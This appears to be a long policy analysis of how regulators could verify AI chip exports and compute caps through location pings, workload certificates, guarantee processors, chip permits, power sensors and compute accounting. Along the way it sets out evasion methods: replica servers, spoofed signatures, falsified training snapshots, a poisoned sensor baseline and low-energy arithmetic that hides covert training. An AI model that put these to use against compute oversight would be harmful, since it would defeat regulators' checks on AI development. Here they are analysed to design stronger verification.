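Fake servers can fool an inspector who visits a warehouse, but they cannot produce a timed signature from the real chip. In charges brought in 2026, the US Justice Department alleges that smugglers showed inspectors fake machines in place of the real servers. *AI Chip Smuggling*, by the British research institute BISI, describes the same method, in which a company passes its audit with non-functional replicas and sends the real chips elsewhere.

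An inspector who counts cases and reads labels has little chance of detecting a replica, which can have the right case and a copied label but not the missing chip's secret key. If the inspectors had connected each machine to power and requested a signature, the replicas would have failed at once. With a remote system, officials might have become suspicious without a visit, because a large group of the importer's declared chips would never have responded from their approved site.

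The signatures would not have revealed where the chips had gone. Smugglers would be unlikely to connect stolen chips to a landmark server, and a missing reply does not distinguish a chip switched off in a Malaysian warehouse from one running behind a firewall in Shenzhen. The missing replies also would not have identified who moved the servers, who paid for them or whether the importer knew. Prosecutors have to establish these things from shipping papers, bank records and witnesses.

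### What CSET found about pings and inspections

Feldgoise wrote CSET's 2026 study of location checks with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. As he describes it to Tavenner, they reviewed five categories of method:

- physical inspections, in which somebody visits the site
- mail-in inspections, in which the owner sends chips in for examination
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which may use satellites, the networks a chip connects to, or pings

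Each method of checking a chip's location was judged on four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Only physical inspections and pings met all four. The others all fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. Video inspections, for example, are insecure because the chip's owner holds the camera.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that had passed, physical inspections and pings. For each scenario, they modelled each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be likely to detect. Physical inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than pings.

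The result is strong within the model, since running so many scenarios shows that the ranking does not depend on one choice of numbers. But the scenarios add no observations of real smugglers, and they all share the model's structure. The result also measures cost, not staffing. A method that costs less per detected chip may not need fewer officials, because the savings could come from software, servers or companies' own compliance staff.

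Inspections unsurprisingly did worse, since a second visit to a site costs about as much as the first, while a second ping costs almost nothing. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies used to track sensitive chips by having employees watch over the production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. That is expensive and hard to do for millions of chips.

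IAPS estimates that a delay-based system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. This looks low beside the $2.5 million a year that EPA's sulphur dioxide data system costs. The estimate covers the technical system but not the officials who would follow up its results. Even if it is several times too low, the sum is small for an industry in which a single chip can sell for $30,000.

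In its summary of the cost analysis, CSET concludes that combining a ping system with a small number of physical inspections would probably be most effective. Feldgoise considers inspections especially useful for following up on suspicious results. He also says that pings have serious limitations. According to Voltgrid News, one of the most important is that they cannot show who is using a chip. The outlet adds that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. For example, a smuggler who had extracted a chip's secret key could sign replies from anywhere.

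Feldgoise expects location checks to generate leads for BIS and make smuggling more expensive, though he calls the size of the deterrent effect unknowable. He sees the aim as finding and breaking up large smuggling rings, because no enforcement system could stop every smuggled chip.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of location check on advanced AI chips that leave the United States, through the Chip Security Act. The version filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June gives the Commerce Secretary one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted".

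*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the definition of a mechanism that the House Foreign Affairs Committee adopted in March. The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination, so a mechanism can be outside the chip. Pings are another option, and the Commerce Department decides which to require. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) lists facility inspections, companies' own statements and ping-based signals as options.

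Earlier drafts were stricter. The edits in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extend the deadline from 180 days to a year. They also require chips to be "secured by" security mechanisms rather than "outfitted with" them, which leaves more room for measures outside the chip.

This flexibility matters for staffing. CSET advised BIS to accept any method that meets its four criteria, and found that inventory tools do not meet them. Yet *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring". The Commerce Department could therefore satisfy the Act with a method that CSET considers insecure. If it chose on-site audits instead, the Act would increase demand for government or company inspectors.

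Rehman objects in particular to the word "periodic". An owner who knows when auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment out or bring replicas in, so audits should be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are. The definition allows the department to require this but does not oblige it to.

The Act would also require chipmakers to report chips that may have been diverted to restricted buyers, and would require the Commerce Department to study further methods, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

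The sponsors of the Chip Security Act are trying to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill would include it along with two other chip bills. The last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed was Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported his support on 3 December.

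Faisal wrote the next day that congressional leaders might release the final defence package within the week. They could still change the wording. If the President signs the June version this month, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

### Whether chipmakers can do it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America. But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in private technical discussions that they could of course implement the measures. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

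Nvidia's products now support Foster's recollection, which would be weak evidence by itself because he has an interest in the answer. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor chips across their data centres. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require *neoclouds* (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. Voltgrid News reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and lets customers verify identity and location for BIS audits. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which models it covers or what happens to a customer that refuses.

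The spread of Fleet Intelligence is strong evidence that chips can report on themselves at scale. But it relies on attestation, so it does not show that a worldwide network of landmark servers would give reliable distances. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), written for the Heritage Foundation, mentions a demonstration of the landmark method with H100 chips. A demonstration with willing participants is still much easier than a check on people who want it to fail.

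Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the idea is unworkable for a different reason: a chip's location does not show who controls it. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company's regional customers, or it might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The article concludes that meaningful tracking would require vast infrastructure, international cooperation and intensive verification.

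This is right about remote use but goes too far about smuggling. If a chip's ping response shows it is in Singapore, it has not been taken to Shenzhen, whoever its customers are, and BIS would no longer have to send anyone to check. Pings verify only location, so officials need other evidence, such as the cloud company's contracts and payment records, to learn who the customers are. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location, its user's identity and the purpose of its use as three separate things to verify.

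### New targets for attackers

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, warns that location checks would create new targets for attack, both in the chip and in the network of servers. Attackers could probe a chip that has to answer outside messages. The servers would collect records of where valuable equipment is, and someone who took control of the servers could falsify results or make thousands of compliant chips seem to have stopped responding.

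The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that pings use security features that advanced AI chips already have. It also rejects a comparison with the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to read messages. A location check has no such feature. The fund adds that companies would hold the location data and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

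The reply is more convincing about the chip than about the network. If a chip can already sign attestations, signing one more random number adds little risk, though the software that handles the request could still have a flaw. Landmark servers would be new systems that someone would have to protect. Leaving the data with companies reduces the danger of government surveillance, but data stolen from a company may be just as useful to a thief as data stolen from an agency.

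It also limits what BIS can learn. Without a direct feed, the agency would depend on companies to notice problems and report them, even when the suspect was a good customer. BIS staff would not have to do the monitoring themselves, but they would have to spend some of the time saved auditing the companies' monitoring.

### Chips in transit, in storage and offline

A chip can reply to a location check only when it has power and a network connection. It has neither between the factory and the data centre, where smugglers have some of their best opportunities. As Feldgoise explains to Tavenner, AI chip designers often do not sell directly to the final user. A chip may go through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller first, and each sale is another chance to divert it.

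A regulator could set a deadline for the first reply, say 60 days after export. That would limit how long a diversion could go unnoticed, but the chips might be in China for most of that time. The regulator would also need to know about each sale, or it wouldn't notice when a chip failed to reply. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) suggested that BIS require notification whenever controlled AI chips are exported, re-exported or change owners. IAPS similarly recommends combining delay-based checks with a central chip registry.

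Spare chips pose a similar problem for longer. An honest data centre operator keeps some in storage to replace broken ones, and these might not respond to location checks for a year. The EPA's treatment of broken smokestack monitors suggests a partial answer, which is to put the burden of missing responses on the owner. The owner could, for instance, have to connect the spares for an hour each quarter or pay for an inspector to see them. Connected chips would sign a reply, so replicas would not pass this check.

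Some sites never connect to the internet, usually for security. For these sites, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points to on-site audits, which the bill allows. This exception is reasonable, but it brings back the risk that smugglers could show inspectors fake machines. An auditor could reduce that risk by bringing a portable landmark server and collecting signatures from the chips on site. Without this check, claiming to be offline would be the easiest way to evade the system.

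Older chips add to the number that people must check. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia supports the attestation behind Fleet Intelligence only on its recent generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The demonstration on H100s suggests that earlier models could support some form of location check, but someone would have to install the software on chips that are already abroad, and owners who had bought smuggled chips would have a strong reason not to install it.

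### From a silent chip to a court case

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS currently has no reliable way to know where exported chips end up (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). Location checks would give it earlier signals, so it could direct its few enforcement staff to the most suspicious cases. How many staff this saves depends on what counts as one agency's workload.

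In an invented example, 100,000 exported chips are at 200 sites. Each visit takes two officials a week including travel, or 80 staff hours. With visits alone, the agency goes to each site once a year and finds one suspected smuggling scheme. With pings, 40 sites produce an unexplained result each year. Officials settle most of these by telephone or from records, at 10 hours each, but have to visit 10 of the sites. They also visit 10 other sites at random. Because pings cover every connected chip all year, they lead to five suspected schemes instead of one. Each scheme takes 2,000 hours to investigate.

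| Work in a year | Visits only (hours) | Pings and a few visits (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Running the ping system | – | 3,600 |
| Routine or random visits | 16,000 | 800 |
| Explaining odd results from the office | – | 400 |
| Visits to follow up odd results | – | 800 |
| Investigating suspected smuggling | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| **Total** | **18,000** | **15,600** |

At 1,800 hours a year per employee, the staff needed for checks falls from about nine people to three. The agency becomes far better at finding smugglers, but with investigations included, its total staff only falls from ten people to just under nine. If it cut its staff to match the saving in visits, most of the five schemes would wait for an investigator while the chips stayed in use.

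How the software groups alerts also affects the workload. Eight chips often share one server, so a broken network card could produce eight alerts, and a power cut at one data centre could produce thousands. Staff would have too many alerts to review unless the system first combined them by site, owner and shipment. The agency would also have to decide how long a chip may go without responding. A one-week limit would catch a diversion sooner than a three-month limit, but it would flag many more sites that were only moving or repairing equipment.

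If companies ran the checks themselves, as the bill's supporters expect, they would take over most of the office work in the table, but officials would still do the visits and investigations. The 20 visits in the ping column total 1,600 hours, nearly a full working year for BIS's one officer in Southeast Asia and Australasia.

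## Chips that certify what they were used for

A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but enforcing a compute cap also requires evidence of what the chip was used for. Many proposals for getting that evidence from the chip itself build on a scheme that Yonadav Shavit published in 2023. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes this scheme and the designs that followed.

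In Shavit's scheme, firmware on the chip saves snapshots of the model's *weights* (the numbers that training adjusts) from time to time during training. The firmware computes a fingerprint of each snapshot and stores it or sends it to a server that the regulator trusts. Inspectors later collect the logs from a sample of chips. To check them, they can re-run the training between two neighbouring snapshots on a cluster that both sides trust. If the result roughly matches the second snapshot, the developer probably did train the model as declared.

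Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips for 100 days, which takes 24 million chip-hours, and saves a snapshot every hour, dividing the run into 2,400 segments. If the developer has falsified a tenth of the segments, inspectors who re-run 30 at random have a 96% chance of picking at least one of the false ones. Re-running 30 segments takes 300,000 chip-hours, or 25 days on a trusted cluster of 500 chips.

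Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a developer could leave fewer traces of cheating by joining the records of two different runs, so that only one step is false. A random sample would almost certainly miss that step. Researchers have since proposed tests that take little compute, so the regulator can apply them to every segment, such as checking whether each snapshot has memorised the data it saw most recently. They have also proposed random starting weights and a random data order that the regulator can verify. Experiments on these defences are limited, and nobody can fix the data order in advance when a model generates its own data during training.

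Later designs keep re-running as one possible check, but rely more on records that the hardware signs while the job is running.

### Following one training job

Baker and colleagues explain how security features of the kind already built into AI chips could produce a *workload certificate*, a signed record of what a chip or cluster ran. They have treaties between states in mind, but a national regulator could use the same method. For the 100-day job, it might work like this:

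1. Each of the 10,000 chips proves its identity by attestation, and the regulator's server looks it up in the register. The chips also check one another, because the developer could otherwise connect some unmonitored chips and run hidden work on those.
2. The same attestation shows that the chip's firmware and system software are on the approved list. A feature called *secure boot* prevents the chip from starting with anything else.
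3. The developer declares the job. It states whether the chips will train a model or run a finished one, and which parts of memory will hold the weights, the training data and any users' data.
4. The system software checks the declaration against what the chips do. In training, for example, chips repeatedly pool their results to update the weights, so the data declared as weights should show that pattern.
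5. The system software signs a certificate. It contains fingerprints of the code, the data and the weights before and after training, with a list of the chips and how long they ran.
6. The regulator's software verifies the signatures and calculates the compute. If each chip averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the total is about 3.5 × 10²⁵, roughly a third of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Staff see the file only if a check fails.

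The fingerprints of the weights make it harder to disguise a large training run as several small ones. Ansari cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND that a developer could disguise the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, as 58 separate runs. With certificates, the regulator's software could detect that each run started from the weights the last one produced, and add the runs together.

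The fourth step is the hardest, and Baker and colleagues list it as an open research problem, because a developer can disguise its code or hide a model's weights inside harmless-looking output. An approved list works for firmware, which changes fairly rarely, but researchers change their training code all the time, so most jobs would have a fingerprint that isn't on the list. Until software can analyse new code reliably, a person has to read it, and close to 100% of jobs could be flagged.

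Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are working on simpler versions that use trusted execution environments. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), EQTY Lab's system uses the keys in the processor and the AI chip to sign a record of the software first loaded. A temporary key signs any code or data the developer loads later. Such a system gives an auditor much better evidence than a company's own report, but it saves little reading, because in the near term the auditor would go through the detailed logs by hand to decide whether the job was allowed.

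It also depends on chips that attackers can often break. Baker and colleagues cite a count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technology. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wrote that Nvidia's confidential computing worked only within a single server, while a frontier training run uses thousands. Ansari repeats this limitation a year later but relies on a report from April 2025, and Nvidia had already suggested by then that its next generation would remove it.

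Petrie and Aarne think this level of security may be enough for domestic regulation. A company would find it hard to hide a large project to attack its own chips, since its staff could report it and investigators could search its premises. A foreign government could hide one more easily.

### What a certificate leaves open

A sound certificate shows which code ran, on which chips and for how long, but not whether the developer was truthful about the purpose. If a company declared that a model was for drug research and later used it to design toxins, the certificate would be the same as if it had kept to drug research. Officials still have to judge the purpose from contracts, test results and interviews.

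A developer might also withhold a certificate. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip could count the certificates it produces and store the count where the owner cannot edit it. A count of 40 when the regulator has received only 39 certificates would reveal the omission. The regulator could also add up the chip-hours on all the certificates and look for a shortfall.

Neither method covers chips in an unregistered data centre. Petrie and Aarne note a related weakness in software-based systems, which make records hard to falsify but do not stop anyone from running other software that keeps no records.

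### A secure processor beside the chip

With workload certificates, the chip being checked also produces the evidence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, or flexHEGs, would have a separate processor produce it instead. The British research agency ARIA commissioned a three-part study of the idea. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes a *guarantee processor* that sits between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre, inside the same tamper-proof enclosure as the chip. It can inspect the data and instructions that pass in and out of the chip.

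The guarantee processors of many chips would combine their records and sign one statement, for example that training a model took fewer than a certain number of FLOP. The regulator would not learn the exact figure or see the code. Because the guarantee processor is small and separate, its designers could publish the whole design for outsiders to check, which chipmakers are unlikely to do with an AI chip.

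It could also repeat some of the AI chip's work to check that the chip is computing what it should. Petrie and Aarne calculate that double-checking one of the 192 identical computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip would take about 1/192 of that chip's power.

Reporting is the basic function, and blocking is optional. The owner, a regulator or a group of governments could load rules into the guarantee processor, such as a ban on training above a certain size without a safety test. The processor might also have to install a firmware update every three months, and stop the AI chip from working if it doesn't. If someone opens the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys and may permanently disable the chip.

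Manufacturers could build the guarantee processor into new chips or add it to existing servers. One promising place is the network card, which handles traffic between servers and which data centres can replace. Amazon already fits its own network cards. But a card can monitor less than a processor built into the chip, and an attacker can separate it from the chip more easily.

### Permits that a chip needs to keep running

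Neither of these designs deals with a chip that never had the right software or a guarantee processor. With chip permits, known in the literature as *offline licensing*, a chip stops working unless it regularly receives permission, so the regulator can switch off a smuggled chip without finding it.

In the firmware version described in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), a permit is a small signed file. It names the chip, gives the number of clock cycles the chip may run, and carries a serial number higher than any the chip has used, so nobody can use the same permit twice. The chip counts down the cycles as it runs and halts at zero. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes allowances in FLOP instead, which would turn the permit into a compute cap for each chip. A milder design would slow a chip with an expired permit to 1% of its normal performance.

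A regulator can learn almost nothing from a permit alone about how the chip used its allowance. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest combining permits with certificates. The regulator would renew a permit only after receiving acceptable certificates for the previous period, so an undeclared data centre would soon be useless.

An attacker with physical access to a chip can sometimes make its firmware accept a false signature by disturbing the chip's voltage during the signature check. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each of which controls an essential function and requires its own permit. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. Ansari doubts that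 40,000 is enough once designers add protection against attacks that measure or disturb the chip's power supply.

Software would have to issue these permits, under rules that officials set, because there would be too many for people to issue one by one. Petrie calculates two billion a day, assuming a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two permits per block a day. If the permit server went down, chips all over the country could stop. Petrie suggests making each permit last several days so that engineers have time to restore the connection. Even so, the regulator would need people on call at all hours.

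*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) presents permits as an option for when AI risks warrant them or when governments are dealing with less trusted actors.

| Design | What it shows | Reports or blocks | Works on chips already sold | Estimated time to deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload certificates | Which code ran, where and for how long | Reports | Yes, if the chip has secure boot and a protected key | Simple versions exist; no date for secure ones |
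| Guarantee processor built into the chip | The same, plus whether the job followed set rules | Reports, and can block | No | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
| Guarantee processor added later | Much of the same, depending on where it connects | Reports, and can block | Yes | Sooner, but no firm estimate |
| Permits in firmware | That the chip kept within its allowance | Blocks | Possibly, with the manufacturer's help | Sooner, but no firm estimate |
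| Permits in the chip's circuits | The same | Blocks | No | 5.5 to 8 years |

The estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years comes from Petrie and Aarne. They allow one to four years to change the leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier training. If the manufacturer began work in January 2027, the new chips would have displaced the old ones sometime between autumn 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large data centres by 2027, but by their own figures only versions that avoid redesigning the chip could have met that goal. The last row uses an estimate, cited by Ansari, that mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

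### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari sorts 20 hardware-related mechanisms by how close they are to use. Some appear in more than one row of the table because a simple version is ready before a secure one.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' usage records; software that recognises training on cooperative customers' machines; power meters; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; refusal of cloud access; export controls; licensing based on developers' reports |
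| Near-term: needs engineering but no new research | Workload recognition that withstands evasion; identity checks on cloud customers; location checks; chip registers; attestation with commercial trusted execution environments; limits on cluster networks; controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Needs research and development | FLOP counters on chips; attestation of whole training jobs; re-running of training; flexHEGs; attestation that withstands physical attack; off-switches; remote disabling; permits that hardware enforces |
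| Speculative | Training that starts only when several parties sign; limits on chip-to-chip links built into chips; political acceptance of remote disabling |

This is discouraging for a regulator short of staff. Ansari counts six mechanisms as *verification*, meaning that they confirm a developer's claims, and only one of these, physical inspection, is in the top row. The other mechanisms in that row monitor activity from outside or restrict access, and many depend on records that companies keep. Nearly all the designs that would replace an inspector's judgement of what a chip ran are in the third row, which is for ideas that are technically plausible but lack a working prototype.

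Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work, not on tests, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. Some parts of these systems exist. Baker and colleagues mention an open-source version of workload certificates with limited functions. They also mention a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools. Petrie and Aarne refer to a flexHEG prototype that measures power use.

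Industry is developing attestation for its own reasons. Kovacs (2026), in *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation*, reports that AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the security company OPAQUE and one other organisation have created a common standard. It covers AI agents in use, not training runs, but a regulator might be able to reuse the format. OPAQUE has also published a standard that ties a model's weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that its public demonstration used synthetic evidence, not real chips.

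No one yet knows how much the more ambitious designs would slow a training run. Ansari finds that published work has not addressed how much performance would suffer if all of a chip's traffic passed through a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that companies would tolerate a 1–2% rise in cost in normal circumstances, or 5% if regulations required it. For a $10 billion data centre, 5% is $500 million, enough to pay many inspectors, although the developer would bear the cost rather than the regulator.

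### A sensor on the power cable

The most detailed recent experiment avoids any slowdown by measuring the chip from outside. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. Software learned the current's pattern during permitted use (running an already trained model or sitting idle) and flagged everything else.

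The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. One disguise alternated short bursts of training with ordinary work. The software detected all 188 bursts that Kimpson scored, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Earlier systems had learned from examples of training, and Kimpson notes that one caught only 43% of training under a disguise it had not seen.

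These are strong results for a narrow question. The sensor can show that a data centre declared as serving customers is not training a model, but Kimpson did not test whether it could distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one. The test used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector.

False alarms could matter more for staffing than missed training. If each chip produced one every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce more than 27,000 a day. That rate is based on a single alarm, which is far too few to establish the true rate. Software could probably ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off thousands of sensors at once, but an experiment on one chip can't show how well that would work.

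The method also gives inspectors the new task of controlling what runs on the developer's own chips while the permitted work is recorded there. A developer that secretly trains a model during the recording can keep the system from detecting hidden training later. In one of Kimpson's tests, a minute and a half of training (18 windows) in about half an hour of recordings was enough to make one kind of hidden training undetectable. The system raised no extra false alarms and still flagged undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with a known training job would have noticed nothing wrong.

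David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* (1 December 2026) that the technical tools "aren't ready to deploy today". The experiments support that view.

### Seals, repairs and sampled chips

Each design would replace some visits and paperwork with maintenance of the verification system itself.

| Design | Inspector tasks it could remove | Inspector tasks it would add |
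|---|---|---|
| Workload certificates | Comparing compute reports with logs; visiting sites to see what software runs | Approving firmware; reading unfamiliar training code; checking sampled chips for tampering |
| Guarantee processor | Most of the code reading, if automatic checks work | Checking installation and seals; supervising repairs; testing updates |
| Chip permits | Tracking down missing chips before they can do harm; shutting down violators' machines | Auditing chips from the factory; dealing with failed renewals |
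| Current sensor | Routine visits to confirm that a site is not training | Installing sensors; supervising recordings; following up alarms |

Checking for tampering takes few hours because a forbidden training run needs many chips, so inspectors can examine a random sample. If a developer has altered a tenth of the chips at a site and inspectors can recognise an altered chip, examining 29 at random gives them a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the site has 10,000 chips or 100,000. If the developer has altered only 1%, they need to examine about 300 for the same chance.

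However, recognising an altered chip may require a laboratory. To detect changes made at the factory, Petrie recommends dismantling and imaging a sample of chips. Baker and colleagues note that modern chips can have up to 100 layers, which technicians remove and scan one at a time. This work destroys the chip and requires semiconductor specialists, who would be even harder for a regulator to hire than ordinary inspectors.

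Repairs would take up more routine time. A technician who opens a sealed server to replace a part leaves the same signs as tampering would. In a hypothetical example, 20 data centres have 1,250 sealed servers each, and technicians open one server in ten every year. If an official had to attend each of the 2,500 repairs for two hours, that would take 5,000 hours a year, the work of nearly three full-time employees.

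The regulator could avoid most of those visits by having companies swap the whole sealed unit and send the broken one to an approved workshop. Officials would then inspect the workshop and a sample of the returned units. Sealing each chip instead of the whole server would also reduce visits, because technicians could replace fans and power supplies without breaking a seal.

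## Counting a data centre's chip-hours against a cap

Nobody can yet say when secure workload certificates will be ready. A regulator could manage with weaker evidence if it only had to show that a forbidden training run would not fit into the time a developer's chips had left over. This method is *compute accounting*. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss it for treaties between states, but a national regulator could use it in much the same way:

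1. The developer lists every AI chip at a site, and inspectors compare the list with what stands in the racks.
2. The developer logs what each server did in each hour, including the hours when it was idle or broken.
3. The regulator draws entries from the log at random and tests whether they are true.
4. Software subtracts the explained chip-hours from the total. The site passes if the remainder, plus any false entries the tests could have missed, is too small for a forbidden run.

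### How small the remainder has to be

The answer depends on the cap and on the speed of the chips:

**Chip-hours for a run = FLOP in the run ÷ (useful FLOP per second per chip × 3,600)**

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year, so the run would need only 0.8% of them.

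| Size of the forbidden run | Chip-hours | Share of the site's year | Share the developer must explain | Time if the whole site worked on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.9 million | 0.8% | More than 99% | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | 8% | More than 92% | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 694 million | 79% | More than 21% | 289 days |

An honest developer might struggle to meet the limit in the first row. Chips break, wait for data and restart after crashes, and three days of unexplained downtime a year would exceed it. The second row, which matches the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, leaves room for these ordinary interruptions. Faster chips lower the limit in every row, because a chip that does twice as much per hour halves the share of chip-hours that a run needs.

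The last column shows how often the regulator would have to check the accounts. To catch a developer that used the whole site for the smallest of these runs, it would have to check every few days. It would also have to carry the remainder forward from one check to the next, because a developer could spread a run over the year using a small share of the chips.

### From a declared job to chip-hours

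Counting the hours that chips were busy is fairly easy, because an electricity meter on each server can show when they were in use. It is harder to show that a declared job needed all the hours the developer booked to it, and Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do so.

The simplest method is to assume that the developer worked efficiently. The regulator divides the job's FLOP by the most that a well-run chip could do in an hour, and accepts only that many chip-hours as explained. The job in the earlier example kept 10,000 chips busy for 100 days, or 24 million chip-hours. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the job ran at 40% of peak. If the regulator believes that a skilled developer could have reached 50%, it will accept 19.2 million chip-hours, leaving a fifth of the total unexplained even though nobody cheated. The same one-fifth gap over a year at the 100,000-chip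 site would be 175 million chip-hours, more than twice what a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the regulator could compare the training job with similar ones elsewhere, or help the developer reach the assumed efficiency. Either option would require engineers who know how to run large training jobs, and a regulator would struggle to hire them.

A regulator could instead estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips use, but operations differ in how much energy they take. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on Nvidia A100 chips. The energy per operation ranged from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros, to 19.5 picojoules. Even within one number format it varied by a factor of two, mostly because of the numbers being multiplied. An operator could therefore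 run its declared work on numbers that take less energy to multiply and use the energy saved for hidden work, and total electricity use would still be consistent with the declared work alone.

The hidden work can use only the energy the regulator cannot attribute and the time the declared work leaves free. The researchers calculated the most hidden work that could fit within both limits, as a share of the operations the chip could do at peak speed in the declared format. Each row of the table keeps the knowledge or assumptions of the rows above it.

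| What the regulator knows or assumes besides the power reading | Hidden work it cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy that the declared work takes, from re-running it at the same clock speed | 34% |
| Hidden work takes at least as much energy per operation as the AI model layers in the experiment | 7.1% |
| The chip was loaded and running throughout | 5.9% |

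The first figure exceeds 100% because hidden work could use a faster number format. These figures are worst cases, but Kimpson and colleagues also built a working attack that hid 41% while using the same energy as a run with no hidden work.

Comparing these figures with the caps requires a conversion, because a training run uses only part of a chip's peak speed. At 40% of peak, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 8% of the site's chip-hours but only 3.2% of its peak capacity. If the A100 results held for 100,000 newer chips, even the last row would leave room for almost two such runs. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need 32% of peak capacity, so the regulator could rule it out under the assumptions in the last two rows. The second row also requires the regulator to know the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet determine from outside. Without the clock speed, that row's figure returns to about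 100%. Power readings can therefore support a high cap, but not the caps Congress is discussing.

The third approach compares a chip's detailed pattern of power use with the pattern that the declared job should produce. Kimpson tested an early version that uses an electrical current sensor. The system can fail if its recordings of permitted work are incomplete, even if nobody has tampered with them. When all the recordings left out idling, the system raised an alarm almost the whole time the chip idled, so staff would have noticed at once. When idling was missing from the recordings used to teach the software but present in those used to set the alarm threshold, the system silently missed all 188 bursts of hidden training. Inspectors could have exposed that fault by running a known training job on the chip.

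A developer may also inflate the declared work, for example by adding useless steps to the code or reporting the same job twice. Baker and colleagues propose software that searches for unused calculations and duplicates, and they consider unused calculations the hardest of these tricks to catch.

### Random checks

As in the search for altered chips, the regulator can rely on a random sample. If a share *f* of the log entries is false and it tests *n* of them:

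**Chance of finding at least one false entry = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

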